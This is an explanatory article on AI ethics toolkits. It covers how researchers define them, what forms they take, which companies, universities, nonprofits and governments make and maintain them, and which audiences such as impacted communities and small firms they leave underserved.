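# AI ethics toolkits: what they are, who makes them, and what forms they take

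## What is an AI ethics toolkit?

An AI ethics toolkit is a set of tools or materials that gives people specific guidance on ethical problems in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a hiring program might rank women below equally qualified men, or a benefits system might turn people down for reasons nobody can explain to them. Technology companies, universities, charities and public bodies have made such toolkits, mainly for people who build AI systems and sometimes for people who buy them or are affected by them. Companies usually call this kind of work responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

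AI ethics toolkits can take very different forms. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* announced a library of Python code that developers can use to measure whether an AI system puts some groups of people at a disadvantage, and then try to reduce that disadvantage. The design firm IDEO's *AI & Ethics* (2019) offers a deck of cards with four design principles and ten activities for teams that develop data-driven products. Both are toolkits because they collect materials for an ethical purpose and give users something to do, such as running a measurement on a dataset or working through an activity with colleagues.

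### Where the category begins and ends

The most useful working definition comes from Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a close reading of 27 AI ethics toolkits. They start from a loose idea of a toolkit as a curated collection of tools and materials, in the way that a first-aid kit is one. They then applied three tests to each candidate:

1. Its audience has some connection with the design, deployment or use of AI systems.
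2. It gives that audience specific guidance or actions to take, which may be technical, organisational or social.
3. There is some sign that people use it.

Unlike the other two requirements, a sign of use doesn't help define a toolkit, since an unused toolkit is still a toolkit. It works better as a filter for deciding which toolkits to study. Wong and colleagues could not measure adoption directly, so they checked whether practitioners had put the toolkit on their own lists of resources, how high it ranked in search results, and whether outsiders had contributed to its code. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) used the same indicators, looked for recent use, and narrowed 21 candidates to 6.

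Whether something is called a "toolkit" doesn't determine whether it is one. Wong and colleagues treat the word as their own category, and it never appears in some of the objects they studied. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) note in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* that makers also call their work a "tool", a "framework" or simply "software".

Berman and colleagues also place toolkits between high-level principles and mathematical formulas. Principles such as "AI should be fair" are generally too abstract to apply directly, and bare formulas for things like fairness take a lot of expertise to use. A formula in a journal article therefore isn't part of a toolkit until somebody implements it in code, with documentation and a tutorial, so that a working developer can run it.

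Some frameworks count as toolkits and others don't. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, for governments, calls itself a risk management framework, but it clearly qualifies because it comes with a guide and worksheets. A framework that only arranges ideas under headings would not. Wong and colleagues also left out ethical oaths, which commit a person to behaving well but don't supply a procedure, though they did include one toolkit that uses oaths, Design Ethically. They also excluded items that were mainly research papers, and FairSight, software that seemed to have little presence outside the paper introducing it.

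Classroom material is the most debatable exclusion. Wong and colleagues excluded the Value Cards, a deck for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, because they were interested in working practice. The same reasoning would exclude Duke University's 2025 *AI Ethics Learning Toolkit*, despite its name. But students become practitioners, and other bodies define the category more broadly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explicitly counts educational material as a "tool" in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

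That catalogue is not a toolkit either, because it helps a reader find a tool but gives no guidance on any particular AI system. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found 938 entries in it on 17 July 2025. The OECD sorts them into technical tools such as software libraries, procedural tools such as checklists and template policies, and educational tools such as courses. The entries also include 24 trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet set criteria. Many of the 938 would fail at least one of the tests above, so the total is not a count of toolkits, but it does show how wide the surrounding field is and why no sample of 27 should be treated as the whole of it.

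### Models, lifecycles and stakeholders

Most toolkits deal with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives rules from examples. The result is a model. To make one that predicts whether a borrower will repay, a developer collects records of past loans and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match what happened in those records. The model can then score a new applicant. It may behave as if it had a rule such as "refuse people from this district", even though nobody wrote one. According to IBM Research, two common causes are prejudice in the labels on past cases and data with too many or too few examples of some group.

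A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups, such as the difference between the approval rates of men and women. A mitigation algorithm changes a model's data, training or outputs to improve such a number. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), code toolkits for fairness mainly contain these metrics and algorithms, and AI Fairness 360 has over 71 metrics and 9 mitigation algorithms.

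The AI lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* lists them as planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. GSA's *Understanding and managing the AI lifecycle*, a guide for US federal agencies, describes teams returning to each step many times. The stages matter for toolkits because the available remedies change from one stage to the next. Before building anything, a team can decide that the system is a bad idea. After collecting the data, it can check for missing groups. After launch, it can monitor the system for problems, repair it or withdraw it, each of which costs more than changing the plan early.

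A practitioner is anyone whose job includes designing, building, buying, deploying or overseeing AI systems, such as a data scientist or a city procurement officer. Wong and colleagues use the broader term "stakeholder" for people who might use a toolkit, others involved in making and deploying a system, and anyone the system may affect, directly or indirectly. A job applicant rejected by a screening program is a stakeholder even if she never learns that the program exists. She belongs to the program's impacted community, the people it affects who neither build it nor choose to use it.

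### From principles to toolkits

AI ethics toolkits began to appear around 2018, when many organizations were publishing ethical principles for AI. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) put the number of such documents at more than 70 in three years, from companies such as Google and IBM, governments and academic groups. The documents had much in common. In a review of 84 of them cited by Morley and colleagues, transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. But an engineer could read them all and still not know what to change in her code. Morley and colleagues called the principles the "what" of AI ethics and the missing practices the "how". They also cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources to help with ethical questions.

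The release dates of the early toolkits fit this account fairly well. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) dates most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to 2018. IBM made its tools public on 19 September of that year (Vanian, 2018, *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*). Beth Smith, a general manager at IBM, explained the release by saying, "It's time to translate principles into practice" (Biometric Update, *IBM launches real time algorithmic bias detection tools*).

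The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit came out in the same month. Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018) traces it to news stories about flawed algorithms in bail and sentencing decisions, and reports that a Johns Hopkins University centre and its partners, including the city of San Francisco, had begun work in earnest that February. In a statement reposted by The Living Library, they said they had found plenty of policy papers "but nothing practitioner-facing with a repeatable, manageable process". Deon, an ethics checklist for data scientists, was available by 29 October 2018, when Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018) covered it. IDEO's cards followed the next summer.

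The methods in the code toolkits are older than the toolkits themselves. IBM Research's announcement lists papers from 2012 to 2018 as the sources of its metrics and algorithms. It also names eight existing open-source projects on fairness, including Aequitas and Audit-AI, which Wong and colleagues later studied. LIME, a program for explaining individual predictions that is also in their sample, goes back to a 2016 paper. The packaging of these methods changed around 2018. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) lists moving fairness algorithms from research into industrial use as a main objective, and the makers of the government toolkit and the card deck had a similar aim for people who do not write code.

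### An early map of the tools

Morley and colleagues wanted to know which AI ethics tools already existed, and suspected that the problem was getting them to developers. An earlier interview study at five companies had found that developers there knew ethics might matter, but their employers seemed to give them no tools for dealing with it. So Morley and colleagues drew up a grid and tried to fill it with existing tools.

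The grid's rows are five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability (people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it). Its columns are seven stages of development: making the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment, and monitoring. To fill the 35 boxes, the researchers searched three research databases and Google between February and mid-July 2019. They checked more than 1,000 results for relevance, whether a developer could act on them, and whether they applied across industries, and reviewed 425 sources in all.

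The row for non-maleficence shows how the grid works. A team making its business case would start from a set of principles for building privacy in from the beginning. At the design stage, it would do a step-by-step privacy impact assessment. When preparing data, it could run code that removes any data the program does not need. While building, it could follow a tutorial on making models resistant to inputs an attacker has designed to fool them. In testing, it could use a method for verifying that an autonomous agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. For deployment, there is a list of questions that policy and legal advocates can ask a public body, and for monitoring, there is a structured privacy audit. These resources are of very different kinds, and toolkits have typically contained a similar mixture ever since.

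Tools for beneficence were almost all for the planning stages, and the grid had few tools for deployment. The fullest box was explicability at the testing stage. Morley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because explaining a model's output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They doubt that the resulting tools do much for the people affected by a model's decisions. One popular kind of explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If a model refused someone a mortgage because of their gender, the lender could truthfully say that a much higher income would have changed the outcome, without mentioning gender.

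They also judged most of the tools hard to use. The vast majority came with little help on how to apply them, and even the open-source code often had limited documentation and required a high level of skill.

Papademas and colleagues later found that transparency was the most common aim among the 938 entries in the OECD catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness, with explainability far behind. Much of the difference from the grid may come from the labels rather than from a change in the field's direction. In the grid, explicability includes documentation and traceability as well as explanation, whereas the OECD counts transparency and explainability separately. Morley and colleagues also concede that real projects do not move neatly through the grid's seven stages, and that their search missed tools that companies keep to themselves and tools made for a single industry.

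The gap they described has narrowed but not closed. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry and concluded that companies have adopted toolkits more widely, but that the tools often fit particular products and workflows badly. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) still lists abstract language and insufficient practical guidance among the common barriers.

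### The 27-toolkit sample

Morley and colleagues mapped methods of every kind, many of them academic papers, whereas Wong and colleagues looked for finished packages as a practitioner would. In May and June 2021 they ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit", "AI fairness toolkit" and "values design toolkit", and followed up references in recent research papers that surveyed toolkits. They found 57 candidates and excluded 30: seven that seemed to have little use, five that had nothing to do with AI, five that offered only information or advocacy, four for classrooms, four that were behind paywalls or otherwise revealed too little to analyse, two for professional education, two that were primarily research papers, and one that was not in English.

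The remaining 27 toolkits are a sample chosen for variety. When the three researchers disagreed about a candidate, they favoured range, so a toolkit that closely resembled one already on the list was less likely to be included. A statement such as "11 of the 27 contain open-source code" therefore describes the sample and cannot be used to estimate the proportion among toolkits in general. All three researchers live and work in the United States and searched in English, which they acknowledge may have shaped the result. One of them worked at Microsoft Research and drew on his knowledge of industry teams' habits, and several of the toolkits are Microsoft's. The searches took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so the sample includes nothing made in response to the chatbots and AI agents that followed. The sample is still valuable because the researchers read every toolkit closely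 and published the full list.

The table gives their count of the forms that these toolkits take, with an example of each from their list.

| Form | Toolkits (of 27) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for software | 12 | Fairlearn |
| Open-source code | 11 | AI Fairness 360 |
| Exercise or activity instructions | 7 | Consequence Scanning Kit |
| Worksheets | 5 | Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit |
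| Guides or manuals | 5 | Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise |
| Informational websites or reading materials | 4 | Digital Impact Toolkit |
| Checklists | 2 | Deon |
| Cards | 2 | AI Ethics Cards |
| Frameworks or guidelines | 2 | HAX Workbook and Playbook |
| Tutorials | 2 | What-If Tool |
| Proprietary code | 1 | SageMaker Clarify |
| Software product | 1 | Weights and Biases |
| Web-based tool | 1 | Aequitas |

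The counts add up to 55, about two forms per toolkit, because one toolkit often takes several forms. Toolkits that include code nearly always include documentation too. Deon appears under three headings. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* describes it as a small program that adds a checklist to a project's files when a developer types a command.

A toolkit's name is a poor guide to its form. NLP CheckList is software for testing models that process language, and Wong and colleagues class it as code, documentation and examples. The two actual checklists in the sample are Deon and part of the Digital Impact Toolkit. Google's Model Cards are short documents, rather than a deck of cards, and describe a model to the people who may use it or be affected by it. Even when names are accurate, tools of the same form can differ considerably. Sadek and colleagues compare two actual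 decks, Microsoft's Judgment Call and the AI Blindspot cards from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Judgment Call is a game meant to build empathy in its players, while each AI Blindspot card explains something a team may overlook, with examples, recommendations and suggestions about whom to consult.

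## Who makes the toolkits, and who keeps them going?

Technology companies made or helped make 16 of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied, more than twice as many as any other kind of maker. The table gives their count for each kind of maker, and a tally from their list of how many of those toolkits are software. Their counts add up to 34 because six toolkits had more than one kind of maker.

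| Kind of maker | Toolkits | Of which software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 16 | 10 | AI Fairness 360 (IBM) |
| University | 6 | 3 | Aequitas (University of Chicago) |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 1 | Consequence Scanning Kit (Doteveryone) |
| Open-source community | 2 | 2 | Fairlearn (with Microsoft) |
| Design agency | 2 | 0 | AI Ethics Cards (IDEO) |
| Government agency | 1 | 0 | Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit (San Francisco, with others) |
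| Individual tech worker | 1 | 0 | Design Ethically (Kat Zhou) |

The 16 company toolkits come from only eight firms. Microsoft helped make seven and Google three, while Amazon, IBM, integrate.ai, LinkedIn, Pymetrics and Weights & Biases each made one. Microsoft has owned LinkedIn since 2016, so Microsoft and its subsidiary account for eight of the 27 toolkits, more than all the universities together. Much of what the sample shows about how toolkits approach AI ethics therefore reflects Microsoft's approach.

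Companies and universities overlap more than the table suggests. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made LIME, which is listed under the University of Washington. They also made NLP CheckList with Tongshuang Wu, but Ribeiro is listed at Microsoft Research for that toolkit, so it counts as both a company and a university toolkit.

Berman and colleagues' sample of 27 tools had a similar split: 15 from industry, six from academia, three from civil society and three from makers in more than one sector. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they drew part of their initial list from Wong and colleagues' review and the two papers share an author (Michael Madaio). Both teams also looked for signs of adoption, which a large firm's toolkit is more likely to show than a small charity's. Industry is probably the largest source of the toolkits that practitioners come across,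 but samples chosen for variety can't be used to estimate its share of the total.

### What the makers gain

Makers usually publish a reason for releasing a toolkit, but they rarely say what they expect to gain from it. Readers mostly have to infer commercial motives from what the maker sells.

IBM released AI Fairness 360 to put fairness research to practical use. The project description in *aif360*, a record on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, lists finance, healthcare, education and personnel management among the target fields. IBM also sells software and consulting to those industries. A respected free toolkit probably helps those sales, but this is an inference.

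Google has been more open about its own needs. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* explains that many existing fairness tools work badly on large datasets and that Google needs ones that can handle "billion-user systems". Many Google product teams were already using the library when the company offered a test version to outsiders. Google Research's *The What-If Tool* says the company built that tool because developers were writing one-off code to probe each model, which was inefficient and shut out people who don't program.

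Google launched both tools as companions to TensorFlow, its own software for building models. This gives developers who want the fairness tool another reason to stay with TensorFlow, although Google doesn't give this as a motive. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify has a clearer commercial link. It is proprietary, and Wong and colleagues record its audience as "AWS customers", who pay for Amazon's cloud computing.

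Microsoft's seven toolkits are more varied than Google's or IBM's. Three are code, and the others are a card game, a workbook and two group activities. One of the code toolkits, InterpretML, also spreads Microsoft's research, because everyone who installs it gets the Explainable Boosting Machine, an algorithm from Microsoft Research, to try. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026), the listing for the R version, describes the toolkit as a way to train interpretable models and highlights the algorithm as both accurate and easy to interpret. For Harms Modeling, one of the group activities, Microsoft cites its commitment to human rights and a partnership with the United Nations.

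Universities have less to sell. The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy made Aequitas for developers, analysts and policymakers, and offers it as code and as a web auditing tool. Its motives also have to be inferred, but academics generally gain publications and citations from such work, and a policy centre gains a way to reach officials. The web version fits that second aim because officials can use it without writing code.

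Nonprofits in the sample mostly produced guides and activities. Doteveryone, a British nonprofit, made the Consequence Scanning Kit, a manual for a group session about what a product might do to people. Doteveryone presented the session as "an Agile event", referring to a style of software development in which teams work in short cycles with regular meetings. A nonprofit that wants to change how companies behave has good reason to fit its activity into meetings they already hold.

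Wong and colleagues also list DrivenData, which made the Deon checklist, as a nonprofit, but it appears to be a business. DrivenData's *Government* page describes it as an "SBA small business", a term from the US Small Business Administration. Under that agency's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does SBA define "business concern or concern"?* (2024), such a business must be "organized for profit", with an exception for small agricultural cooperatives. DrivenData's *Privacy policy* (2019) calls it DrivenData, LLC, and the rules of one of its competitions call it DrivenData, Inc., but neither name shows whether it is a nonprofit, because a nonprofit can also be a limited liability company or a corporation.

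The mistake is understandable because much of DrivenData's work is for charities and public bodies. DrivenData's *Impact Report* counts 97 consulting projects and 69 competition projects from 2014 to 2024, for partners including the World Bank and NASA. In the report, DrivenData lists the ethics checklist among its open resources for the field and gives a motive for such work, arguing that sharing software and knowledge helps data science for social good to progress. A well-known checklist presumably also helps a consultancy find clients and recruits. Reclassifying DrivenData as a company would make the count 17 companies and 5 nonprofits, and none of the five remaining nonprofit toolkits contains software.

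IDEO and Kat Zhou both made materials for designers. IDEO, a design consultancy, argues in its cards that AI technologies "must be grounded in human needs", a view that also supports its business. Zhou, who appears in the list simply as a tech worker, made the exercises and worksheets of Design Ethically. No organisation is listed behind her toolkit, so its upkeep presumably depends on her own time.

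### Governments, international bodies and sector groups

The only government maker in the 2021 sample is a city, but national and international bodies now make toolkits too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI RMF Playbook, a collection of suggested actions for applying its AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore's government developed AI Verify, which combines software tests with checks on a company's processes, then handed its development to a foundation with corporate members. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers an ethical impact assessment to help public bodies apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021.

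A body that has written a framework or recommendation has a clear reason to make a toolkit, because it wants organisations to follow the document and often cannot compel them. Such documents also shape toolkits that other people make. A US toolkit added to the OECD catalogue on 27 August 2026 links a team's test results to NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act, giving the team a record to show for each release. An Irish handbook, added in June, guides police, border and immigration authorities through their duties under the same Act. In 2021, teams typically used a toolkit because they wanted to do better than the law required. Some newer toolkits help teams meet legal obligations, which gives the makers a steadier market.

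The catalogue grew out of the OECD report *Tools for trustworthy AI*, which set out a framework for comparing tools and planned a public database based on it. Makers and third parties can submit entries. A program also collects popular projects from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and ChatGPT fills in some of the labels before a review. According to the OECD, the catalogue's partners include NIST, the European Commission, the British government and groups representing business, trade unions and civil society.

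Papademas and colleagues' figure of 938 entries dates from July 2025, and the catalogue has changed since. In late August 2026, its front page showed 20 entries added that summer. But the OECD also removes any entry that goes two years without an update, so the total may not have grown. Some of the summer's additions are not AI ethics toolkits, such as Spain's public language models, one of Amazon's AI models and a program that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

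Companies can use a listing as publicity. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and called them "approved tools". The catalogue carries a disclaimer that neither the OECD nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools. OECD staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a listing isn't evidence that a product works.

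Organisations that serve a single sector have also begun to make toolkits. Julie's Bicycle, a British charity that works on climate change with the arts, released an AI guide for freelancers and small creative organisations on 16 October 2026. The charity says in *Shaping Ethical AI Use* that it developed the guide in response to demand from the sector. The guide includes a decision tree for matching an organisation's use of AI to its values. One of the options is to give up AI completely, which a large technology company would be unlikely to help people do with its own products. The guide also has an "AI rider" for negotiations with venues and funders, adapted from the list of conditions that performing artists have long attached to their contracts.

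### Which toolkits are still maintained?

A code toolkit needs regular work even if nobody wants new features. It depends on a programming language and other people's packages, which keep changing, and without repairs it eventually stops installing on an up-to-date computer. The AI Fairness 360 instructions in Ecosyste.ms' record cover Python 3.8 to 3.11 and warn that the toolkit needs specific versions of many packages, which may conflict with a user's other projects. Fairlearn has kept up better. According to Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, its latest version drops support for Python 3.9 and adds it for 3.13.

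There is no reliable figure for how many of the 27 toolkits survive in late 2026. Release and code records exist for five of the code toolkits, but they stop at different dates. Piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, lists release dates for two of them on its *fairlearn* and *interpret-core* pages. RepositoryStats, which tracks GitHub projects, dates the latest release of AI Fairness 360 to February 2025, and Ecosyste.ms covers Google's two tools.

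| Toolkit | Last recorded activity | State |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Release, 7 June 2026 | Maintained |
| InterpretML | Release, 17 March 2026 | Maintained |
| Fairness Indicators | Code change, 29 April 2025 | Open in May 2025, unclear since |
| What-If Tool | Code change, 11 September 2024 | Open in April 2025, unclear since |
| AI Fairness 360 | Release, 8 April 2024 | Under a foundation, little activity in 2025 |

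Two of the five toolkits were clearly active in 2026, and both are at least partly Microsoft's. Five toolkits are too few to estimate a survival rate for the full sample of 27, especially since these five are well known and come from large companies. The other 22 may be less likely to have stayed active.

When Berman and colleagues collected 243 tools in late 2022, they excluded only five as obsolete or impossible to find online. But most toolkits were at most a few years old then, and the count misses any that were still online but no longer maintained. Sadek and colleagues looked for signs of recent use and were left with 6 of 21 candidates. This suggests that neglect is a larger problem than disappearance, although some toolkits may have users they couldn't see.

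AI Fairness 360 shows that a toolkit can be popular and hosted by a foundation yet still be neglected. Its GitHub account now hosts projects of the LF AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Its home page has moved to a new IBM address since Wong and colleagues made their list. But Ecosyste.ms recorded only two changes to the code in a year ending in 2025, while people or automated systems were downloading the package more than 21,000 times a month. Seventy-two contributors had made 358 changes since the project began, and about 45% of those came from one person, Samuel Hoffman.

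### When a maker stops

Companies sometimes stop working on a toolkit, as Google did with its Model Remediation library, which is not among the 27. The library was a companion to Fairness Indicators for developers who wanted to reduce the harm a biased model does to its users. Google last changed the code in March 2023, and by September 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed the library as archived, without giving a reason. Anyone can still read and copy the code of an archived GitHub project, but its maintainers no longer accept fixes. Only 42 GitHub users had marked the library as a favourite, compared with 349 for Fairness Indicators.

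An open-source licence lets outsiders keep developing a toolkit from their own copy, called a fork. This is a weak safeguard, because a fork also needs maintainers and users have to find it. GitHub users have made 884 forks of AI Fairness 360. One of them, published as a separate package, had 51 downloads in one month, while the original had 21,647. Proprietary toolkits lack even this safeguard. Only Amazon, for example, can repair the code of SageMaker Clarify.

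Cards, worksheets and guides are easier to keep in use. Sadek and colleagues wanted to use the AI Blindspot cards in online workshops but couldn't get the source code of the digital version, so they rebuilt the cards as a slide presentation. In the same study, they could copy the Nokia toolkit directly because they had access to its code. Documents can also remain available after the organisation that made them closes. Doteveryone closed in 2020, but Wong and colleagues still found its Consequence Scanning Kit in 2021.

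When a nonprofit closes, what happens to its work often depends on whether anyone planned for it. DrivenData's co-founder Peter Bull raised this problem when Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia nonprofit that helped people claim government benefits, shut down. In *What a non-profit shutting down tells us about AI*, he argues that people should treat what such organisations produce as public goods and look for ways to keep using it. Benefits Data Trust did not make AI ethics toolkits, but the argument also applies to them. Anyone with a copy of the Consequence Scanning Kit can still run a session, but its makers are no longer there to add questions about chatbots or AI agents.

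## Who are the toolkits written for, and who is left out?

Most AI ethics toolkits are for the people who build AI systems. In the 27-toolkit sample, developers and data scientists are the most common audiences, with six toolkits each, followed by designers with five. The table lists all the audiences that Wong and colleagues recorded. The numbers add up to 43 because some makers name several audiences.

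| Group | Audiences, with number of toolkits |
|---|---|
| People who build AI systems | Developers 6, data scientists 6, designers 5, product or implementation teams 3, builders and other technology professionals 3, analysts 2, user experience teams 1 |
| Others inside an organisation | Managers 2, executives 1, internal stakeholders 1, team members 1, organisations in general 1 |
| People outside technology companies | Policymakers or government leaders 3, advocates 3, customers 1, vendors 1, civil society organisations 1, community groups 1, users 1 |

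The last row overstates how well the toolkits serve outsiders. The "customers" are Amazon's cloud customers, who use SageMaker Clarify on their own models. One of the three toolkits for advocates is the Consequence Scanning Kit, whose "user advocates" join a session with the product's own team. Just three of the 27 toolkits are only for community groups, advocates or civil society organisations: the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, AI Now's Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit and the Digital Impact Toolkit.

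### What users need to know already

Only people with the knowledge a toolkit requires can use it on their own, whatever audience its makers name. Anyone can download Fairness Indicators, but its users need to know TensorFlow. The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit requires familiarity with Scala, a programming language, or Spark, a system for processing large datasets. A compliance officer who wants to know whether a hiring model treats women fairly would need a developer to run either toolkit and explain the result. Wong and colleagues, borrowing a word from Shannon Mattern, write that toolkits "summon" particular users through the expertise they require.

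Toolkits without code can also have a narrow audience. The company integrate.ai's guide for consumer businesses recommends showing business leaders "why fairness and transparency are good for business". An executive could use that argument in a budget meeting, but a rejected loan applicant could not act on it.

### Which jobs and stages have tools?

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, studied a much larger collection of 226 tools. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of research papers, for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI auditing" and took the top 100 results for each. This gave them 1,313 different papers, to which they added the tools in five earlier reviews. They then removed irrelevant papers, and tools that were too vague or too narrow.

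They then recorded which roles each tool was for and which stages of the AI lifecycle it covered. Their category of designers includes product managers and compliance experts. An end user is someone who uses a model's output to do a job, such as a call worker deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate. The family in such a report belongs to the impacted community.

The percentages in the table are based on the 82 tools whose makers reported checking in some way whether the tool was usable or effective. The two halves of the table are separate lists, and each adds up to more than 100% because a tool can cover more than one role or stage.

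| Role | Share of tools | Lifecycle stage | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% | Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Designers | 53.7% | Data processing | 53.7% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% | Validation | 51.2% |
| End users | 11.0% | Data collection | 50.0% |
| Impacted communities | 9.8% | Testing | 47.6% |
| | | Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| | | Monitoring | 26.8% |
| | | Deployment | 23.2% |
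| | | Value proposition | 17.1% |

Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that the imbalance between the 64 tools for developers and the eight for impacted communities comes from a common view of developers and designers as the main people in AI development. They argue that this imbalance leaves real problems unaddressed. In one study they cite, senior workers on a child abuse hotline were more likely than others to pass a report on for investigation. Even if a developer made a model's scores perfectly fair, the decisions could still be unfair because workers respond differently to the same score.

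The stage at the bottom of the table, "value proposition", is when an organisation asks whether an AI system would be better than what it does now. None of the 82 tools helps end users at that stage, and only one helps impacted communities, a Microsoft activity called Community Jury that brings a product team together with people its system may affect. So these two groups, who have the most to lose, have almost no tools for saying that they don't want a system at all.

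Kuehnert and colleagues also argue that many of the tools for end users and communities help only after launch, such as a browser extension that shows people who is targeting them with political advertisements. But their own list of validated tools only partly supports this, because for impacted communities it has five tools at the problem formulation stage and two at the monitoring stage.

Their conclusion about leaders is also too strong. They take the shortage of tools for leaders as a sign that leaders are adopting AI without fully understanding its benefits or risks. But leaders may rely on their organisation's ordinary legal and risk procedures, which a search for responsible AI tools would not find.

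The 9.8% figure for communities leaves out at least one relevant toolkit. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is among the 226 tools but not the 82, although its makers tried it out with community groups. Kuehnert and colleagues also excluded tools for governments and policymakers, so their figures can't show which tools officials have. This exclusion seems to apply to officials who make rules for AI rather than those who use it, because the 226 tools include the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit and a US Government Accountability Office framework for federal agencies.

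### Who applies a tool and who reads the result?

The people who apply a tool are often not the people who use what it produces. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, recorded the two groups separately for the 39 documents, out of 169 they collected on AI ethics, that offered a practical tool. Developers, quality assurance staff and the people responsible for delivering a product usually apply these tools, and senior managers read the resulting reports. Regulators and other oversight bodies are sometimes among the readers but never apply the tools.

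Users and customers of an AI system apply only two of the 39 tools. Ayling and Chapman's "voiceless" category, which covers marginalised groups and the natural environment, appears in three tools, once as applying the tool and twice as using the output. The list of roles they adapted from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI had similar gaps, so they added users, customers and shareholders.

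Ayling and Chapman compare the tools with environmental impact assessments. In many countries, the law requires public consultation as part of these assessments before anyone builds a dam or a road. Sixteen of the 39 AI tools are impact assessments, but only five of those include a process for participation. Nearly all of the 39 are for organisations assessing themselves, usually with no requirement to publish the result. A legal duty to consult wouldn't fully solve this, because environmental law often leaves "participation" undefined. Buyers have better support than the public, since about a third of the impact assessments deal with purchasing AI systems.

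The two reviews seem to disagree about the early stages of the AI lifecycle. Ayling and Chapman found many tools for the business case and design stages, while Kuehnert and colleagues found few. The reviews sampled different kinds of tools, and impact assessments are used earlier than fairness code. They also classified tools differently, Ayling and Chapman by when people use them and Kuehnert and colleagues by the stage they address. For example, a questionnaire about training data that is filled in at the start of a project would be an early tool under the first method and a data collection tool under the second.

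### Small firms

Small firms also build and buy AI systems, but few toolkits suit them. For *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (2021), Crockett, Colyer and colleagues held roundtables and workshops between July 2020 and June 2021, mostly around Manchester in England, to find out what such firms needed. Participants found official guidance on AI and data protection long and complicated, with no practical advice on how to apply it. One data scientist "did not know some of this existed". Several liked the Consequence Scanning Kit, but said using it would depend on having the staff and time.

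The researchers then reviewed 77 toolkits against 33 criteria, with at least two experts scoring each toolkit:

- 83% had no training material, such as step-by-step instructions or a user guide.
- 69% had no worked examples or case studies.
- 27% offered something like a quick-start guide.
- 90% showed little or no evidence that any small firm had adopted them.

The last figure is based on what toolkit makers had published, so it may miss some small firms that used these toolkits. But the other figures give plausible reasons for low uptake. Even the top-ranked toolkit, Microsoft's Responsible Innovation collection, had no worked examples or training guides. Another highly ranked one, the World Economic Forum's workbook on buying AI, is 54 pages long. *SMEs and Explainable AI* (Wright, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Australian small and medium-sized firms, similarly argues that smaller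 firms are less likely than large ones to have the time or resources to learn about AI ethics principles and how to apply them.

Of the 77 toolkits, 53% gave the public no say in the design of a system, and only six strongly supported public involvement. The firms were unsure how to involve the public, doubted that it would help them and worried about revealing trade secrets. Crockett and colleagues suggest that cities or regions could set up shared juries of residents, so that a small firm could get public opinion on a design without organising its own jury.

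### Calls to involve outsiders

Larger companies may have the money to consult outsiders, but their toolkits rarely explain how. Wong and colleagues found many instructions to involve people from outside the company but very little guidance on how to find them, recruit them or act on what they say. Microsoft's Harms Modeling, for example, tells teams to seek more information from the people they have identified as possibly harmed. The team still has to work out how to reach those people, which of them to invite, whether to pay them and what to do if they object to the whole product.

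The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit goes a little further and recommends community engagement that is "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware". But it offers no specific way to take power into account, so a city official could agree with the recommendation and still hold a meeting where nobody feels able to criticise the city.

The toolkits also tend to give outsiders a small part in the process, typically "raising concerns" or "providing input" while the company makes the decisions. Harms Modeling recommends doing its main exercise collaboratively, but the collaborators it lists are developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers, business decision-makers and others involved in building the technology.

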